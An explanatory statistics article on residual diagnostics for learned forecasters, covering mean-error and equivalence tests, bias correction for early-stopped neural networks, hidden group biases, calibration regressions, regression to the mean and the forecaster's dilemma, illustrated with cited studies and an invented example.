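# Residual diagnostics for learned forecasters: testing for bias, autocorrelation and unequal error variance

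## What forecast errors can reveal about a model

Residual diagnostics look for patterns in a statistical model's errors, which are the observed values minus the predictions. If the errors tend to be positive in winter, or if a large error today usually means another one tomorrow, then part of the error was predictable and a better model would have avoided it. Such checks are routine in regression analysis and carry over to forecasting with little change. Gneiting and Resin (2021) call model diagnostics and forecast evaluation "two sides of the same coin" in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*.

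A learned forecaster is a model that gets its forecasting rule from data. It may be a regression with three coefficients, a neural network that predicts tomorrow's temperature, or a language model that gives a figure for next year's inflation. A fitting procedure adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs come close to the outcomes in a set of past cases. In a large network the resulting rule is hard to read, but anyone with the forecasts and the outcomes can still examine the errors.

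### Errors, residuals and held-out data

Write y for the outcome and f for the forecast. The forecast error is

e = y − f,

so an outcome of 62 after a forecast of 57 gives an error of +5, and a positive error means that the forecast was too low. The sign is a convention. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, subtracts the other way round, and a reader who compares two papers has to check this first.

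The textbook section *3.4 Evaluating forecast accuracy* describes a forecast error as "the unpredictable part of an observation" rather than a mistake. This is true in the ideal case, but real errors usually contain a predictable part too. Residual diagnostics test for this part, called systematic error, which could have been predicted from information available when the forecast was made.

"Residual" means the same difference, y − f, but many textbooks keep the word for the data that the model learned from, for which "training residual" is a safer name. Fitting makes training residuals look good. In a least-squares regression with an intercept (a constant term), they sum to exactly zero and have zero correlation with every predictor in the model (OTexts, *7.3 Evaluating the regression model*). They also have zero correlation with the fitted values, because those are a weighted sum of the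 predictors. Since these residuals always average zero, testing them for bias can't show whether the model's forecasts are biased.

Training residuals can become useless for diagnosis when a model has enough parameters. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer, 2022), a guide for actuaries and data scientists, describes models with so many parameters that they pass through every training point. Their training residuals are all zero, but they may still make large errors on new cases.

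A small example in *5.3 Metrics* has a mean error of about −0.005 on the training data and −0.33 on two later years, 1988 and 1989. Two years are far too few to establish a bias, but the near-zero mean error on the training data does not show that later forecasts are unbiased either, because the later years were not used to fit the model.

Diagnostics therefore need held-out data, meaning cases that played no part in the fitting. Fissler and colleagues recommend putting all rows from the same customer into either the training set or the test set and, for time series, making every training case older than every test case. They also warn about using the same held-out cases repeatedly. In their example, an analyst compares a thousand random forests (models that average many decision trees) that differ only in their random seed, and picks the one with the lowest error on a validation set. That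 forest did best by chance, so its errors on those cases will look smaller than its errors elsewhere.

Fitting data and test data are harder to separate when a model updates itself. *onlineforecast* (Bacher, Bergsteinsson and colleagues, 2021) presents software for energy forecasting that can estimate a model's coefficients in two ways. Ordinary least squares uses the whole period at once, so its predictions for March draw on data from June. Recursive least squares steps through the period and updates the coefficients from past data only, which gives out-of-sample predictions. However, the software still tunes some settings, such as the rate at which the model forgets old data, by minimising the error over the whole period, so a strict check also needs days outside that period.

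Held-out errors can show a real bias even when the model was fitted well, because conditions can change after the training data were collected. Roads in Switzerland have become safer, for example, and Fissler and colleagues point out that a model of accident claims from the year 2000 will do badly on data from 2015 to 2020, though it may have been a good model in its time.

### The training loss fixes the target

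An error pattern can be called a fault only if we know what the forecast was meant to estimate. Even given everything known beforehand, tomorrow's outcome has a range of possible values, and the forecast must summarize that range with a single number. The best number depends on the loss, which is the penalty for each error, and the model is fitted to minimize its average.

Take squared error, e². If the forecast is some number c, the expected loss is

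E[(y − c)²] = Var(y) + (E[y] − c)²,

where E stands for the average over the possible outcomes and Var for their variance. The forecaster can do nothing about the first term. The second is zero when c equals the mean. So squared error aims at the conditional mean: the average outcome among cases with the same information.

The median minimizes expected absolute error, |e|. Raising the forecast c by a small amount reduces the error by that amount for every outcome above c and increases it by that amount for every outcome below. Moving c therefore lowers the expected error until half the probability lies on each side. Pinball loss weights absolute error by α when the forecast is too low and by 1 − α when it is too high, with α between 0 and 1. By the same argument, the best forecast is the α-quantile, the level that the outcome stays below with probability α. At α = 0.9, the loss for a forecast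 that is too low is nine times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount, so the best forecast is a high one.

Each target comes with its own quantity that should average zero. Fissler and colleagues tabulate these, and in the sign convention used above the main ones, for outcomes on a continuous scale, are:

| Training loss | Target | What averages zero for an ideal forecast |
|---|---|---|
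| Squared error | Conditional mean | The error, y − f |
| Absolute error | Conditional median | Share of outcomes at or below the forecast, minus 1/2 |
| Pinball loss at level α | Conditional α-quantile | Share of outcomes at or below the forecast, minus α |

The choice between the first two rows matters a great deal when the possible outcomes are skewed, but hardly at all when they are symmetric, because the mean and the median are then equal. In the insurance data that Fissler and colleagues use, the average workers' compensation claim in the training set cost 13,001, yet two fifths of the claims cost 461 or less. One of their models minimises squared error on the logarithm of the cost. Converting its predictions back from logarithms does not give the mean cost, so they had to multiply the converted predictions by 6.64 to remove the bias on the training data.

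Gneiting uses a simulated asset price to show what can happen when the error measure doesn't match the quantity being forecast. Each day's value is the square of a normally distributed number with mean zero and a variance σ² that changes from day to day. A "statistician" knows σ² and forecasts it, which is exactly the conditional mean. A "pessimist" forecasts 0.05 every day. Across 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has a much lower mean squared error than the pessimist (5.07 against 7.61) but a slightly higher mean absolute error (0.97 against 0.96). A forecaster who knows σ² would minimize expected absolute error by forecasting the conditional median, 0.455σ², which gives a mean absolute error of 0.86.

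This last forecaster looks badly biased in a bias check, even though its forecasts are the best possible for the loss in question. The long-run average of σ² in the simulation is 1, so the average error is about +0.55, more than half the average outcome. The check is misleading here because it assumes that the forecasts are means, when they are medians.

*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) gives a less extreme example in a comparison of five forecasters. The best two by squared error score 0.987 and 1.229. Under absolute error, the same mean forecasts rank in the opposite order, 0.729 against 0.706, and the difference is statistically significant. With median forecasts instead, the original order returns, 0.686 against 0.754.

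Economists met this problem when they tested whether professional forecasters were rational. Patton and Timmermann (2005) note in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality* that nearly all such tests assumed squared error. Under other losses, an optimal forecast can be biased and its errors can be correlated over time, so economists may have been too quick to call some forecasters irrational. Under fairly mild conditions, a version of the zero-average rule still holds, in which the slope of the loss with respect to the forecast averages zero at the optimum. For squared error, that slope is proportional to the error, so the ordinary error is the right thing to examine.

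### Why an ideal forecast leaves nothing to predict

From here on the target is the conditional mean. Let I stand for all the information available when the forecast is made, and let f = E[y | I], the average outcome given that information. Since f is itself part of what is known, subtracting it gives

E[e | I] = E[y | I] − f = 0.

In words, the error averages zero given anything known at forecast time. Most of the diagnostics follow from this one line. Let z be any quantity in I, such as the season or yesterday's outcome. Then

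E[e · z] = E[z · E[e | I]] = 0,

and because the error also averages zero overall, its correlation with z is zero.

The forecast is one such z, so the errors of an ideal forecast are uncorrelated with the forecasts. Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, infer that the variance of the outcomes equals the variance of the forecasts plus the mean squared error. The previous error is another z if the forecasts run one step ahead, because the previous outcome is known by the time the next forecast is due. Successive one-step errors should therefore be uncorrelated too.

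When a model forecasts more than one step ahead, its errors can be correlated even if the model has no fault. For example, a forecast made on Monday for Wednesday comes before anyone knows the error of Sunday's forecast for Tuesday. An unexpected event on Tuesday can throw off both forecasts, so their errors will be correlated. In general, if the model has no fault, the errors of its h-step-ahead forecasts can be correlated up to h − 1 steps apart, but no further.

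A pattern in the errors can be used to correct the forecasts, at least if the pattern is real and lasts. Suppose the errors (actual minus forecast) average b(z) among cases with a given value of z, and b(z) is not always zero. Adding b(z) to each forecast lowers the mean squared error by the average of b(z)².

All these checks are relative to the information in I, which limits what a clean result can prove. In an example from Gneiting and Resin, simplified here to single-number forecasts, each outcome is the sum of two independent standard normal variables, a signal and some noise. One forecaster has the signal and forecasts it, with an error variance of 1. Another has no information and always forecasts zero, with an error variance of 2. Both sets of errors average zero given the information each forecaster had, and neither is correlated with its own past. Only an analyst who also has the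 signal can detect the second forecaster's flaw, because its errors have a correlation of 0.71 with the signal. The textbook section *3.3 Residual diagnostics* therefore warns that such checks are useful for finding unused information but are "not a good way to select a forecasting method".

The proof concerns the true conditional mean, which a fitted model only estimates from a finite sample. Patton and Timmermann (2011) caution that with estimation error the results need not hold in finite samples. A small departure from zero may mean only that the training set was small, so it makes sense to check how large the departure is before looking for its cause.

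### Two requirements and two conveniences

The derivation does not assume a normal distribution or constant variance. Patton and Timmermann's 2005 proof requires little beyond finite means and variances. Yet many people learn residual diagnostics as a list of four equally important checks, so they may judge a forecaster whose errors aren't normally distributed as harshly as one whose errors are all positive.

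In *Forecasting in R*, Hyndman calls zero mean and no correlation "essential" properties of forecast errors. Constant variance and normality are useful for computing prediction intervals, the ranges meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. If errors are normal with a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation s, the interval f ± 1.96s around a forecast f contains the outcome 95% of the time, and the analyst needs only s to set the width of every interval. When s varies from case to case, a single width is too narrow for some cases and too wide for others, though the forecasts themselves can still be exactly right.

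Gneiting's statistician is a good test of the distinction because that forecaster's errors are far from the textbook picture. Their variance, 2σ⁴, changes every day. They can never fall below −σ² but have no upper limit, and about 68% of them are negative. They still average zero given everything known at the time of the forecast, so no correction based on that information would lower the expected squared error.

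A nonzero mean error is easy to correct by adding the average error to every forecast. Correlation between successive errors is harder to fix because the model has to use the information in past errors. According to OTexts, forecasts with correlated errors can still be unbiased, but they are less precise than they could be, and their prediction intervals are usually wider than necessary.

### An invented forecaster

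Consider an invented model with invented numbers. It has been through training with squared error, and each evening it issues a forecast of the next day's value of some score that runs from 0 to 100. The record covers 400 successive days, none of them in the training data. The outcomes have a standard deviation of 14.6 points. The lag-one autocorrelation of the errors, which is the correlation between one day's error and the next day's, is 0.3. The rest of the summary is as follows, with the tails ranked by outcome:

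| Days | Number of days | Mean error | Standard deviation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | +0.4 | 5.0 |
| Lowest tenth of outcomes | 40 | −2.6 | 7 |
| Highest tenth of outcomes | 40 | +3.4 | 4 |

Overall, the forecasts are slightly too low. They were too high by an average of 2.6 points on the 40 days with the lowest scores, and too low by an average of 3.4 points on the 40 days with the highest. The errors also vary more at low scores, where their standard deviation is 7, than at high scores, where it is 4. This makes the variance about three times as large at low scores (49 against 16). When the forecast is too low one day, it also tends to be too low the next.

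These figures could suggest four faults in the model: it is biased, its forecasts are not extreme enough, its errors tend to repeat, and it is unreliable when scores are low. Some of these may be real faults that a better model would not have. Others may result only from how the errors were sorted, or from chance over 400 days.

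## Mean error: is the forecaster too high or too low overall?

The mean error is the average of the forecast errors over n held-out cases:

ē = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n.

The mean error estimates the forecaster's mean bias. An unbiased forecaster's errors will almost never average exactly zero over a finite record, so an analyst first has to work out how far from zero chance alone could move the mean.

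If the errors are independent with standard deviation s, the standard error of their mean, which is its typical chance deviation from the true bias, is s/√n. The t-statistic is the mean error divided by its standard error:

t = ē / (s/√n).

When the true bias is zero and n is large, t is more than about 2 away from zero only one time in twenty. By convention, analysts call the bias statistically significant when t is that far from zero.

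The invented forecaster has a mean error of +0.4 over 400 days and an error standard deviation of 5.0. The standard error of the mean is 5.0/√400 = 0.25, so t = 0.4/0.25 = 1.6. An unbiased forecaster would produce a t at least this far from zero about 11% of the time, which is too often to reject the hypothesis of no bias. The 95% confidence interval for the bias runs from about −0.1 to +0.9. These figures assume independent errors, but this forecaster's errors are positively correlated, so the true standard error is larger and the evidence of bias is even weaker.

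A record of forecast errors can have many rows and still cover only a short period. In *Deep Learning for Short-Term Traffic Flow Prediction*, Polson and Sokolov (2017) examined forecasts of traffic speed on a Chicago highway, made forty minutes ahead. The mean error was −2 for a deep network and −7 for a linear model, so both forecast speeds that were too high on average, and Polson and Sokolov call both models biased. But the errors all come from one Monday in July 2013 and were strongly correlated, so they are weak evidence about any other day.

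### Significance, size and equivalence

Because the standard error shrinks as n grows, t depends on the length of the record as well as on the bias. A mean error of +0.4 would give t = 0.5 over 40 days and t = 16 over 40,000 days, though the forecasts would be equally good in both cases. To judge the size of a bias, it helps to split the mean squared error into two parts:

mean squared error = ē² + variance of the errors.

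For the invented forecaster, the mean squared error is 0.16 + 25, so the bias accounts for less than 1% of it. Removing the bias would lower the root mean squared error from 5.02 to 5.00.

The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof that there is no bias. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant test. In model validation, this mistake favors models tested on little data. Robinson and Froese (2004), in *Model validation using equivalence tests*, point out that if the starting hypothesis is that the model is acceptable, a test with little power (a small chance of detecting a real fault) is more likely to pass the model.

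An equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that the model is unacceptable. The analyst first chooses d, the smallest bias that would matter in practice, and then runs two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the bias is −d or lower, and the other that it is +d or higher:

t_L = (ē + d) / (s/√n), t_U = (ē − d) / (s/√n).

If t_L is above 1.65 and t_U is below −1.65, we reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, which supports the claim that the bias lies between −d and +d. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the bias fits inside those limits.

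Suppose a bias of one point would matter to users of the invented forecaster. Then t_L = 5.6 and t_U = −2.4, and the record supports the claim that the bias is smaller than one point. With d = 0.5, t_U is only −0.4 and the test fails. The bias is then neither significantly different from zero nor demonstrably smaller than half a point, which Lakens calls undetermined. The 90% interval runs from about 0 to 0.8, so 400 days of data cannot support a claim much stronger than that the bias is less than 0.8 points.

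Narrower limits require longer records. If the true bias is zero, the approximation that Lakens gives implies about 860 independent days for an 80% chance of passing at d = 0.5, compared with about 215 days at d = 1. The analyst should choose d before looking at the errors, based on how the forecasts will be used. For example, Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, proposes that researchers should not use a language model in place of human subjects if its estimated bias is as large as the effect they hope to detect.

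### Why networks that stop training early are biased

In a least-squares regression, it is the intercept that makes the training residuals average zero. Write each prediction as gᵢ + b, where b is the intercept and gᵢ is everything else that the model computes for case i. The training loss is the sum of (yᵢ − gᵢ − b)², and its slope with respect to b is

−2 Σ (yᵢ − gᵢ − b).

At the minimum this slope is zero, so the residuals in the bracket sum to zero. If they summed to anything else, changing b could reduce the loss.

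Most neural networks for regression also end by adding a constant b, the final layer's bias parameter. The same argument would apply to them if training reached the minimum, but it usually doesn't. Igel and Oehmcke (2022), in *Remember to Correct the Bias When Using Deep Learning for Regression!*, give three reasons. Large networks stop training well before their parameters settle, because further training takes too long or brings little gain. Developers often keep the version with the lowest error on a validation set, even if its parameters are far from their best values on the training data. And each update uses a small random batch of cases, so b is still fluctuating when training ends.

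Insurers noticed this early because their prices have to match their losses in total. *The Balance Property* (Wüthrich, 2026) describes the requirement that a model's total price equal the total loss in the data used to fit it. Common actuarial regressions meet this requirement automatically if they have the standard ("canonical") form and are fitted by maximum likelihood, but newer methods generally do not. *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* (2021) reports that boosted trees and neural networks generally predict totals well below the true total of claims, even on the training data. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) treats the bias of early-stopped networks as well known and corrects each of ten networks before averaging them.

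### Small biases in large totals

A bias too small to notice in single forecasts can account for most of the total error over many forecasts. Over N cases, a constant bias δ adds Nδ to the total error, while independent random errors partly cancel and add only about s√N. For the invented forecaster over 400 days, the bias adds 160 points and chance typically adds about 100. The ratio of the two, 1.6, is again the t-statistic. Over 10,000 days, the bias would add 4,000 points and chance about 500.

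Igel and Oehmcke measured the effect in two experiments, each repeated ten times with new random splits of the data. In the first, a small network and a linear regression learned to predict a gas turbine's carbon monoxide emissions from 11 sensor readings. They trained on 21,733 hourly records, and the researchers compared predicted with actual total emissions over the other 15,000. In the second, a larger image network estimated how many pixels were forest in each of 127,643 satellite images of Denmark, a fifth of which served as test data.

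The correction takes the average residual over all the data used to build the model and adds it to every prediction, which is the same as setting b to its best value. In the table, R² is the share of variance in the outcomes that the predictions account for.

| Task | Model | R² on test data | Error in the test total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine emissions | Linear regression | 0.57 | 0.49% |
| Turbine emissions | Network, uncorrected | 0.72 | 2.21% |
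| Turbine emissions | Network, corrected | 0.72 | 0.34% |
| Forest cover | Average of the training data | 0.00 | 0.96% |
| Forest cover | Network, uncorrected | 0.98 | 0.86% |
| Forest cover | Network, corrected | 0.98 | 0.34% |

The uncorrected turbine network predicted individual hours much better than the regression did, but its error in the total was more than four times the regression's. That error was about 0.05 per hour, compared with average emissions of about 2.4. In the forest experiment, a network with an R² of 0.98 predicted the total hardly better than using the training average for every image would. The correction cut the error in the total by more than half in both experiments. R² stayed the same to the precision shown, because the square of a small bias is a tiny part of the mean squared error.

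The correction does nothing for a model that fits every training point exactly, so the constant for such a model has to be estimated from held-out cases. The random splits also made these experiments easier than real forecasting, because the test cases came from the same period and population as the training cases.

### A median forecast of a skewed outcome

A good median forecaster can fail the t-test, as in the simulated asset price example, and its mean error can be as large as the average outcome. If a product sells five units on 30% of days and none on the rest, mean demand is 1.5 units a day but the median is zero. A model that minimizes absolute error will therefore learn to forecast zero, and its mean error will equal mean demand.

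The same happens with real sales data. *Beyond Model Ranking* (2026) uses M5, a public retail sales dataset, and includes an "oracle" that forecasts the median exactly. The oracle had the lowest absolute error of the methods compared, but its forecasts fell short of actual demand by 46% to 94% in the hardest demand patterns.

*Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026), a benchmark for products with irregular demand, reports a similar pattern among real forecasters. The models with the lowest scaled absolute error, including several large pretrained ones, made cumulative forecasts that were about right or too low. Older methods designed for irregular demand predicted too much demand during periods without sales. The choice of error measure may explain part of this difference, since absolute error rewards forecasts near the median.

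The target can also change by accident, as it did with the workers' compensation model trained on the logarithm of the cost. Avanzi, Lambrianidis and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of case estimate and transactional payment data*, also trained networks on log claims, so their predictions were medians when converted back to dollars. They multiplied each converted prediction by the average ratio of actual to predicted dollar claims in a validation set. They call this factor "quite blunt", but it was crucial for getting the totals right.

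For a median forecast of a continuous outcome, the analyst can replace the t-test with a check that about half the outcomes fall at or below the forecast. If the cases are independent, this share has a standard error of 0.5/√n, or 2.5 percentage points over 400 days. Even if median forecasts pass this check, a warehouse that adds them up to decide how much stock to order will run short, so it needs forecasts of the mean.

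### Biases that cancel

The overall mean error is a weighted average of the mean errors within groups, so opposite biases can cancel. If forecasts are three points too low in winter and three points too high in summer, and each season makes up half the record, the mean error is zero, but correcting each season separately would lower the mean squared error by 9. The t-test on the whole record cannot detect biases that cancel in this way, however many years the record covers.

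A single correction for the whole record can leave bias within categories. Standard actuarial regressions match the observed total within each category they include as a predictor, such as each class of driver. *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* notes that rescaling a boosted model or a neural network restores only the grand total. Some classes of customer may still pay too much and others too little.

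Seasons and customer classes are easy to list, but the groups that matter are not always known in advance. Chagas, Bento and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Regime Bias Auditing for Volatility Forecasting*, let an algorithm find them. Their forecasters predict volatility (how much a price moves) over the next five days for two cryptocurrencies and five exchange-traded funds. The audit has four steps:

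1. A neural network compresses each 64-day window of market data into 64 numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts each asset's training windows into three groups with similar numbers.
3. A stress score, based on volatility, recent losses and similar signals, ranks the groups as calm, intermediate or stress.
4. Each test window gets the label of the nearest group.

The labels use only information available at forecast time, so an ideal mean forecast would have an average error of zero in every group. For each model, the researchers take the largest absolute mean error among the groups, B, and compute

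hidden bias = B / (|ē| + λ · RMSE),

where RMSE is the root mean squared error and λ is a fixed weight. (They also add a tiny constant to the denominator.) The RMSE term stops the ratio from exploding when the overall mean error is close to zero. Four of the models show the range of results, here with positive errors for forecasts that were too low:

| Model | Overall mean error | Hidden bias | Worst group | Mean error there (95% interval) |
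|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticNet (linear) | +0.002 | 0.73 | Intermediate | +0.002 (−0.003 to +0.008) |
| GRU (recurrent network) | +0.002 | 1.25 | Intermediate | +0.004 (0.000 to +0.009) |
| iTransformer | +0.005 | 1.36 | Calm | −0.014 (−0.018 to −0.010) |
| PatchTST (transformer) | 0.000 | 3.49 | Calm | −0.014 (−0.024 to −0.006) |

PatchTST is the clearest case of errors in opposite directions cancelling out. Its overall mean error rounds to zero, but its forecasts were too high by 0.014 in calm periods, when volatility averaged only about 0.026. Calm periods made up 19% of the test cases, so the forecasts must have been too low by about 0.003 on average in the rest. iTransformer's forecasts were too low overall but too high in calm periods, so adding a constant to correct the overall error would make its calm-period forecasts worse.

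The comparison between ElasticNet and GRU is much weaker. Their overall mean errors match to three decimals and their hidden-bias scores are very different, but both intervals for the worst group include zero, so the gap between the scores could be noise. Taking the largest of three group errors also tends to pick out chance deviations. Only 6 of the 15 models in this part of the audit had a worst-group interval that excluded zero. Across all 45 model-group pairs, 11 intervals excluded zero, compared with about two expected by chance. This suggests that some of the biases are real, although all the models were tested on the same days, so false alarms would tend to occur together.

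Bias can also vary along the range of the forecasts themselves, which calls for its own plots and tests.

### When the bias drifts

Adding a constant assumes that the bias will stay roughly where it was. If the analyst adds c to every forecast and the later bias is b, the mean squared error changes by

(b − c)² − b² = c(c − 2b).

The correction therefore helps only while the later bias has the same sign as c and is more than half as large. For the invented forecaster, adding 0.4 helps only if the bias stays above 0.2. If the bias changed to −0.4, the correction would double it.

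In *One-Shot Individual Claims Reserving*, Richman and Wüthrich (2026) rescale a network so that its total matches the training total. This guards against bias as long as claims behave the same way from one accident year to the next, an assumption they state explicitly. On claims whose final cost was already known, the rescaled network's total was 1,072 too high, against a true total of 19,735. A linear regression, which needed no rescaling, was 374 too high. Drift could explain errors of this size, but so could chance, since the estimation error of the regression's total was about 960.

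One remedy is to let the correction vary. Avanzi and colleagues suggest separate factors for earlier and later claims, though they did not test this. With daily forecasts, the analyst can add the average of only the most recent errors and update it each day. A short window follows a changing bias more closely but gives a noisier estimate. For the invented forecaster, a 30-day average has a standard error of 0.9 points even if the errors are independent, more than twice the bias it is meant to remove. Reducing that to 0.2 points would take 625 days, and the bias could easily change in that time.

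## Errors compared with the forecast and with the outcome

When the 400 days were ranked by outcome, the invented forecaster's errors averaged −2.6 on the 40 days with the lowest scores and +3.4 on the 40 days with the highest. This pattern could disappear completely if an analyst ranked the same days by forecast, so it is not enough to show that the model's forecasts stay too close to the average.

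Each ranking corresponds to a plot of the errors, one against the forecast and the other against the outcome. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, calls the first view forward-looking and the second backward-looking. Looking forward means taking all the days with a forecast of 70 and checking what scores followed, while looking backward means taking all the days with a score of 70 and checking what the model had forecast. A good model shows no slope in the first plot, but even the best possible model shows one in the second unless it makes no errors.

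### Errors against the forecast

A forecast is calibrated if outcomes average to the forecast value among all cases given that value:

E[y | f] = f.

An ideal forecast is calibrated, because its errors average zero given anything known at forecast time, including the forecast itself. Individual outcomes still scatter around a calibrated forecast, but the errors average zero whether the forecast is low, middling or high.

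The simplest test is to regress outcomes on forecasts:

y = a + b·f + u,

where u is whatever the line leaves unexplained. For a calibrated forecast, a = 0 and b = 1. Economists call this the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, after Mincer and Zarnowitz's *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (1969). Regressing the error on the forecast gives the same intercept and a slope of b − 1, so the two versions contain the same information.

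Suppose the fitted line is y = 5 + 0.9f, where f is the forecast and y is the outcome. Outcomes average 77 after forecasts of 80 and 23 after forecasts of 20, so the forecasts are too extreme. If the line were y = −5 + 1.1f, the averages would be 83 and 17, and the forecasts would be too cautious. In both cases the errors average zero at a forecast of 50. If the forecasts average 50, the mean error is zero and a t-test on it can't detect either fault.

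Analysts usually test the intercept and slope together, since the intercept alone only describes what happens when the forecast is zero, which may never occur. *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) reports this joint test for quarterly forecasts from surveys that the National Bureau of Economic Research and the American Statistical Association had run since 1968. The inflation forecasts did very poorly on the test and tended to be too low, but forecasts of several other variables did much better.

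A straight-line fit can miss a curved pattern, such as forecasts that are right in the middle of the range and too cautious only at the ends. A reliability diagram can show this pattern because it plots the average outcome at each forecast value against the forecast. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points above the diagonal mean the forecasts there were too low.

Few forecasts share exactly the same value, so the analyst has to group them. Wide groups hide detail and narrow ones are noisy. Gneiting and Resin let the data choose the groups, on the assumption that the average outcome never falls as the forecast rises. Their method, called pool-adjacent-violators, has three steps:

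1. Sort the cases by forecast and treat each outcome as a group of its own.
2. Wherever one group's average is higher than the next group's, merge the two and take their joint average.
3. Repeat until the averages never fall.

If forecasts of 10, 20, 30 and 40 precede outcomes of 12, 25, 21 and 44, the second and third outcomes are in the wrong order. Replacing both with their average gives recalibrated values of 12, 23, 23 and 44. A long flat stretch in the finished diagram means higher forecasts in that range were not followed by higher outcomes.

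Gneiting and Resin also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve could stray by chance. They get it by resampling the errors and attaching them to the forecasts at random, a method they call "crude" because it assumes errors and forecasts are independent. If errors are larger at some forecast values than at others, the band will be too narrow in some places and too wide in others.

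### Why errors slope against the outcome

Take a calibrated forecast and write the outcome as y = f + e. The covariance between the error and the outcome is

Cov(e, y) = Cov(e, f) + Var(e) = Var(e),

because calibration makes the covariance between error and forecast zero. Dividing by the variance of the outcomes gives the slope of the error on the outcome:

Var(e) / Var(y) = 1 − R².

If a calibrated forecast explains 60% of the variance (R² = 0.6), it is too low by about 4 points on average when the outcome is 10 points above the mean, and too high by about 4 points on average when the outcome is 10 points below. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, derive the same result for least-squares regression, where the slope from regressing the prediction on the outcome equals R².

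Regression to the mean is the tendency of forecasts to lie closer to the average than the outcomes they predict. A very high outcome usually results from both luck and conditions that the forecaster could see. An analyst who selects the highest outcomes is therefore selecting the luckiest cases, and the forecast errors include that luck because the forecaster could not predict it.

Tichy, who works on retail forecasting, gives an example from a supermarket. Each item has a true daily sales rate, and actual sales vary randomly around it. The forecaster knows every rate and forecasts it, so the forecasts are calibrated. Yet the forecast was above zero, and so too high, for every item that sold nothing. If no item has a rate above 20, the forecast was too low for every item that sold 25. Whether a given outcome means the forecast was too high or too low depends on what else could have happened.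 A small dealer that sells ten luxury cars in a day is probably having its best day in a decade, and the forecast was far too low. A supermarket that sells ten bottles of orange juice in a day is probably having a poor day, and the forecast was too high.

The formula accounts for the invented forecaster's tails. The errors have a standard deviation of 5.0 and the outcomes 14.6, so

R² = 1 − 5.0²/14.6² ≈ 0.88.

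If the outcomes are roughly normal, the highest tenth averages 1.755 standard deviations, or 25.6 points, above the mean. Multiplying 25.6 by 1 − R², or about 0.117, gives an expected error of 3.0 points for the highest tenth and, by symmetry, −3.0 for the lowest. Adding the overall mean error of +0.4 gives +3.4 and −2.6, which match the recorded errors exactly. A calibrated model with a small overall bias would have produced the same tail errors, so they are not evidence that the forecasts are too cautious.

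The tail errors don't prove calibration either. If the slope of outcome on forecast were 1.1 and the error variance were the same, the expected errors in the two tails would be about 9.8 points apart, 4.9 on either side of the overall mean error. The observed gap is 6.0, with a standard error of about 1.3, so a slope of 1.1 is very unlikely. A slope of 1.05 would imply a gap of 8.1, which the tail errors can't rule out. The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression estimates the slope much more precisely because it uses all 400 days. If the errors were independent, the standard error of its slope would be about 0.02.

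The result 1 − R² is the slope of the best-fitting straight line. When forecasts and errors are normally distributed, the average error follows that line exactly, but with skewed outcomes the average may curve. The calculation also does not explain why the errors scatter more at low scores than at high ones.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasters only after something extreme has happened. Economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, for example, received a lot of attention and a reputation for superior ability. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasters this way penalises good forecasts and rewards exaggerated ones.

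In their simulation, the outcome is the sum of a signal and some noise. The outcomes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with one third of the variance coming from the signal. A "perfect" forecaster knows the signal and forecasts it. An "unconditional" forecaster always says 0. An "extremist" also knows the signal but adds 2.5 to it every time, a huge bias when the standard deviation of the outcomes is only 1. The researchers compared mean squared errors over 10,000 cases and then over only those cases with outcomes above 1.64, roughly the highest 5%:

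| Forecaster | All cases | Outcomes above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's forecasts are by far the worst overall but the best among extreme outcomes. When R² is one third, the perfect forecasts fall short of a high outcome by, on average, two thirds of its distance from the mean. The highest 5% of outcomes average about 2.06, so the perfect forecasts are too low by about 1.4 there, while the extremist's are too high by only about 1.1.

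The same trick would work for the invented forecaster. Adding 3.4 points to every forecast would remove the mean error on the 40 days with the highest outcomes and cut the mean squared error there from 27.6 to 16. Anyone who checked only those days would call this an improvement, but the mean squared error over all 400 days would rise from 25 to 34.

Lerch and colleagues find that the problem is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. When the signal is strong, the perfect forecaster beats the extremist even among extreme outcomes. But that comparison fixes the extremist's bias at 2.5. A smaller exaggeration can still do better on extreme outcomes when R² is 0.88, as in the case of the invented forecaster.

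Selecting cases by forecast avoids the dilemma. Among cases with high forecasts, the perfect forecaster's errors still average zero and the extremist's still average −2.5. This selection is useful for checking whether people can trust the model when it predicts something extreme. It doesn't directly measure how well the model predicts the extremes that occur, which is often what people want to know about floods or heat waves.

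For single-number forecasts, Lerch and colleagues see no obvious way to adapt the usual error measures so that they emphasise extreme outcomes. Forecasts that give a full probability distribution are easier to handle. Suppose F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below z. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score is

∫ w(z) · (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome was at or below z and 0 otherwise. Setting the weight w(z) to 1 above 1.64 and to 0 below it makes the score depend only on the forecast probabilities for high values. Every case still counts, including those in which nothing extreme happened, so a forecaster who always predicts disaster pays for the false alarms. Lower scores are better, and in the simulation the perfect forecaster scores 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. This restores the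 correct order, although the score hardly separates the forecaster who knows the signal from the one who knows nothing.

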